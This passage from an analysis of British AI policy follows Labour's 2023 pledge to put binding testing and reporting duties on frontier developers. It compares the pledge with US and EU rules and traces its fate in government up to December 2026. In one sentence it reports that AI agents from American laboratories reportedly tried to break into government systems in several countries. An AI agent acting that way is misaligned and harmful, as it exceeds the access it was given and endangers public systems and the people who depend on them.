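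Donelan conceded to Clark that "we will eventually have to legislate". Under her department's February response, ministers would do so only if they doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out the voluntary measures effectively, found that existing legal powers were not enough, and were confident that a law would reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation and competition. By then the parties disagreed mainly about how much evidence was needed to justify a law. Rodda thought the possibility of a company refusing to co-operate was enough, while the Conservatives wanted more reason to expect a refusal.

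### Had the US and the EU moved ahead?

Kyle said on 2 November that America and the EU were "moving ahead with real safeguards" and had left Sunak behind. A week later Rodda told the Commons that the US had "mandatory regulation for safety and security".

The American part of the claim was true at the time, though Rodda exaggerated it. On 30 October, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the Commerce Department about their plans to train very large models, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order was binding, but it mostly required disclosure, and models did not have to pass any tests. It relied on powers Congress had given presidents in 1950 rather than on a new law. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, so the American lead lasted less than fifteen months.

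The EU did adopt binding rules, but its AI Act was still a draft when Kyle spoke, and governments were arguing about how to treat foundation models. That month France, Germany and Italy reportedly proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for them, while Spain wanted stricter rules, according to Cooley. Kyle was therefore premature in speaking of real safeguards. The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, and it came into force on 1 August. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents, according to Time. Those duties began to apply in August 2025.

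The two foreign schemes had also settled some of the questions that Labour left open:

| | Labour's pledge | US executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Above an unspecified level of capability | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Presumed to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |
| Who receives the information? | The AI Safety Institute, for test results | Commerce Department | European Commission |
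| Maximum fine | Not stated | None set in the order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop or withdraw a model? | Not stated | No | Yes |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so it covers more models. The Act is the better precedent for Labour, because it bound developers by statute and has not been repealed. But its timetable gives some support to Donelan's warning about speed. The duties on general-purpose models took effect twenty-one months after Kyle's announcement, and the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026.

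### Who devised the policy

The New Statesman credited the duties on frontier developers to Kyle, the only Labour politician LBC quoted on the day of the announcement. Rodda defended the duties in the Commons a week later, in a session where Davies-Jones did not speak. The New Statesman's article mentioned Davies-Jones only as an example of a frontbencher with "tech literacy".

Biden's order may have influenced the list more than any junior member of the team did. Kyle announced his proposed duties for developers three days after Biden signed the order, and both covered plans for training models, safety tests and security. Labour could have reached the list independently, since the British government had also published suggestions on all three subjects before the summit, but the timing suggests that Kyle's team had the American order in mind.

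Davies-Jones came closest to the policy in public with her question about foundation models on 29 June 2023. Powell had called for licences about three weeks earlier, so Davies-Jones was probably following her team's line. She had a technology brief on Kyle's team and may have helped him prepare the November announcement, but none of these accounts shows that she did. She had already moved to her new brief when he added the duty to share test results in February.

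## What Labour did with the pledge in government

Labour won the election on 4 July 2024. On 17 July it set out the laws it wanted to pass in the coming session in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out in Parliament. The government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to put requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but none of the about forty bills it listed was an AI bill. The manifesto's "binding regulation" was still the aim, but it had no draft text or date.

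In November Kyle, now the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the law would come within the next year and would make the voluntary testing agreements binding. In the first half of 2025 ministers repeatedly told Parliament that they were refining their proposals and would consult the public. By June Kyle wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright, which could not come before the next parliamentary session.

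Adding copyright to the bill probably hurt the pledge. The testing duties concerned a handful of companies, but the copyright dispute set AI developers against musicians, film-makers and newspapers, and in a joint bill the duties could advance no faster than the copyright provisions. When Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, the department had still not opened a consultation on the duties.

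### Back to the point of use

Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI in the same reshuffle. When MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, he replied for the government and began with economic growth and the new AI growth zones in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east, according to Parallel Parliament's *ai safety* (2025). Soon after a trip to India, he told a committee that Britain would capture the opportunity of AI "only if people adopt it with trust", according to evidence published by UK Parliament.

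In 2026 ministers defended regulation "at the point of use", meaning that existing regulators would deal with AI in their own sectors. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, still described Britain's system as sector-based in December.

Relying on sector regulators was the approach of the white paper that Davies-Jones had called "already out of date". Labour had never objected to sector regulators as such. In 2024 and 2025 it wanted them to handle most AI, with a separate law for the few most powerful models. Without that law, Labour's approach is close to the Conservative plan and has the same weakness, which is that no sector regulator can make a developer test a model before release.

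Labour had a stronger public body for testing AI than Donelan had in March 2023. By October 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical specialists. But the institute still relied on companies' co-operation, as it had under Sunak.

Those asking for more law included Lord Holmes, a Conservative who has long campaigned for an AI bill covering all sectors. On 4 June 2026 he urged the government to give AI principles a statutory footing and to have businesses appoint officers responsible for AI. He quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

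### Burnham's first autumn

In September 2026, after Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, the Guardian reported that work on an AI safety law had lapsed. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His reply did not rule out a law but contained no plan for one. He also denied having sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for the Times.

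At Labour's conference, Narayan said more bluntly that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far surpass human abilities. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to two lawyers. John Buyers of the firm CMS thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed books may have to pay damages to the copyright owners, but is unlikely to have committed a crime.

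Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI in London. The picture agency sued the company for copying its photographs to train an image generator. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training in Britain and dropped that part of its claim. The case shows that British copyright law does little about a model that a company trains in California and then sells in London. Labour's pledge would have covered that model if it was powerful enough.

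Pressure for legislation grew that autumn. Breese describes reports that AI agents from American laboratories had tried to break into government systems in Australia, Canada and the United States. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its twenty recommendations included due diligence duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

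The government responded on 12 October with a package of measures. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own models. Sunak had made almost the same argument before Bletchley. Narayan said that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and that he would look for ways to strengthen a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords, but he did not mention the statutory code.

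### The clause in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly aims to protect essential services, such as hospitals, power and drinking water, from cyberattacks. On 12 October Narayan was considering whether it could also require organisations to report near misses involving AI and help officials learn from incidents. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents this amendment as a way for the government to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith's critical opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), describes much stronger powers. By her account, ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models, and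 could impose sanctions on companies that refused.

The two accounts are compatible, because a government may need to inspect a model to understand an incident involving it. If Smith is right about the powers, the clause went further than Labour's 2023 pledge in one respect, since Kyle never announced a penalty.

But the clause would cover developers on a different basis from the pledge. Smith explains that a model could fall within the bill if an energy company or data centre used it, because its developer might then count as a critical supplier. Labour's pledge depended on a model's capability, and developers would have had to report before training began. Suppose a company trains a model that can design dangerous viruses and uses it only in its own laboratory. The pledge would have required the company to tell the government before training the model, but as Smith describes the clause,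 the bill apparently would not cover the company until an essential service relied on one of its models.

Smith also complained that ministers had introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, when the Lords had perhaps one day to examine them. Even someone who wants the powers could reasonably object to this, because the government planned to consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers in an Act and Parliament can rarely amend.

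The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described it as proposed legislation going through Parliament. Even after the bill becomes law, the AI powers will depend on rules that ministers write later.

### What the business committee recommended

Byrne's committee began a long inquiry into AI on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs.

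Its first report came out on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs wrote that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". They identified ten gaps, and several of them match what Labour had promised to require:

| Labour's duty, 2023–24 | Closest gaps in the committee's list | Main difference |
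|---|---|---|
| Report before training a powerful model | Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | The committee was also concerned with what a company does with a model before release |
| Test for safety under independent oversight | No legal power to get access to models; no independent verification of safety claims | The committee treated access and verification as separate problems |
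| Keep information secure | Weak containment; too few safeguards for irreversible release | Labour's duty was about security; the committee also covered models that developers release on purpose |
| Share test results | No proof of safety before release; no compulsory incident reporting | The committee also wanted to know what goes wrong outside the tests |

The committee also answered the two questions Matt Rodda had put to Donelan in 2023, about companies that never join the voluntary scheme and companies that leave it. It found that voluntary co-operation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also found no guarantee that anyone will act if the Institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The MPs therefore listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap. Labour's announced duties had not included that power.

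The committee suggested that five approaches might be needed together: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, enforceable digital rights, a criminal offence of misusing models for harm, and an international convention. It said ministers should publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

The duty to prevent harm would change the pledge most. Under Labour's plan, a company could have met every requirement and still released a model it knew to be dangerous. The duty would make that release risky for the company. British employers have a comparable duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, so Parliament does not need to foresee every new machine that might injure someone.

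Such a duty can also be very vague. A general-purpose model that helps thousands of chemistry students may also help one poisoner, and a developer needs to know how much of that risk the law allows. The committee put undefined harms and risk thresholds at the top of its list, which seems right. Without those definitions, courts would have to decide how much risk was acceptable after someone had been hurt.

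### Would a law cost Britain its access?

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyberattack that probably used AI tools. Khan (2026) noted in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham offered four principles, including independent verification, but did not commit to new laws.

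Reynolds explained why not on 6 December, in a BBC interview. He rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. His reasoning, which Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, and Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, both report, comes down to four premises:

1. American companies build the most advanced models, and Chinese companies follow after a delay.
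2. Britain cannot control those companies by passing a law of its own.
3. If it tried, they might stop offering Britain their newest models.
4. Losing those models would do Britain more harm than the law would prevent.

The committee accepted that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Labour already knew this when it made the pledge. Kyle announced it on the day the AI companies at Bletchley, most of them American, made their testing agreement.

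Reynolds said this was "not something any one country could pass a law for". He is right if the aim is to slow AI development worldwide, since Parliament can't order a laboratory in San Francisco to stop training a model. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A Japanese carmaker has to meet British safety standards for the cars it sells here, wherever it builds them. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers in this way.

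The government's cyber clause is also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's argument. If Smith describes it correctly, ministers were asking Parliament for power to inspect and test foreign AI companies a few weeks before Reynolds said that a national law would have nobody to regulate. Reynolds could answer that the clause covers suppliers to essential services, not every frontier model, but he would then be accepting that Britain can regulate a foreign developer when it has a good enough reason.

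Byrne's reply works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committee itself warned that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models and that they are hard to control once released. Even if a British seller refused to offer an untested model, a criminal could still download it.

There is some evidence that companies would stay away if Britain passed a frontier AI law. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, whom Smith cites, found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. If stricter EU rules caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, they affected about four more releases in every hundred. That is a crude estimate, because the EU also has other demanding digital laws, and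 one missing frontier model may matter more than several minor ones. Still, it suggests that delays to some models are much more likely than a general loss of access.

Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials feared, more narrowly, that a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. This fear is easier to understand given Narayan's October statement that the government had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to models before release, including at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland. By then the Institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, a new Google model.

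Byrne's committee could use the same episode to support its side. Ministers have to renegotiate access with each generation of models, so it is not secure, and the companies could withdraw it even if Britain passed no law. Oliver Ritchie's proposal to keep the regulator separate from the Institute might reduce the officials' problem, but a company that objects to any British regulation could still punish the Institute for it.

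Reynolds has a stronger case on whether the loss would outweigh the benefit. In two pilot schemes, government departments used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in their software. If attackers had the latest models and British defenders did not, hospitals and benefit offices would be less safe. But testing models before release would also help defenders by showing them what attackers may soon be able to do. Constantin reports that the Institute found two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. The same week, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become normal practice.

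The balance depends on what the law demands. A company might well avoid Britain if a regulator could delay a worldwide launch for six months. Having to report a training run, or send officials the results of tests it has already done, would give it much less reason to leave. Reynolds's argument is therefore a serious objection to the licence that Lucy Powell proposed in 2023 and to the committee's power to halt deployment, but a weak objection to most of what Kyle promised. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks vanish, though neither Labour in 2023 nor the committee had claimed that it was.

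### Davies-Jones at the Ministry of Justice

Davies-Jones was victims minister for most of this period, from July 2024 to 12 May 2026 and again from 22 July 2026. In that role she dealt with AI as a means of sexual abuse. When she took office, it was already a crime to share a sexually explicit deepfake of someone without their consent. On 7 January 2025 the Ministry of Justice announced that it would also make creating one a crime, and Davies-Jones said that offenders would "face the full force of the law".

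Parliament put the new offence into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and it took effect in February 2026. It also covers people who ask someone else to make the image. Davies-Jones was one of the ministers behind the change, but Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, had already campaigned for such an offence and brought her own bill to the Lords.

In December 2025 the government said it would ban "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. Kendall told the Commons in January 2026 that the ban would go into the Crime and Policing Bill, after people had used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to undress women in photographs. Davies-Jones had helped take that bill through its Commons committee in 2025, before ministers announced the ban.

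The deepfake offence punishes the person who makes or requests the image, while the nudification ban targets whoever makes or supplies the tool. So Labour was willing to put legal duties on AI suppliers when the harm was specific and already happening, the kind Davies-Jones had stressed in 2023. The ban doesn't depend on how powerful a model is, and it would not make a frontier developer test for other harms.

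Her known remarks on AI as a minister are about abuse of this kind. She has made no known statement since 2023 on testing or reporting duties for frontier developers. Ministers have to support government policy in public, and other departments were responsible for frontier AI, so her silence is poor evidence of what she thinks about the delay.
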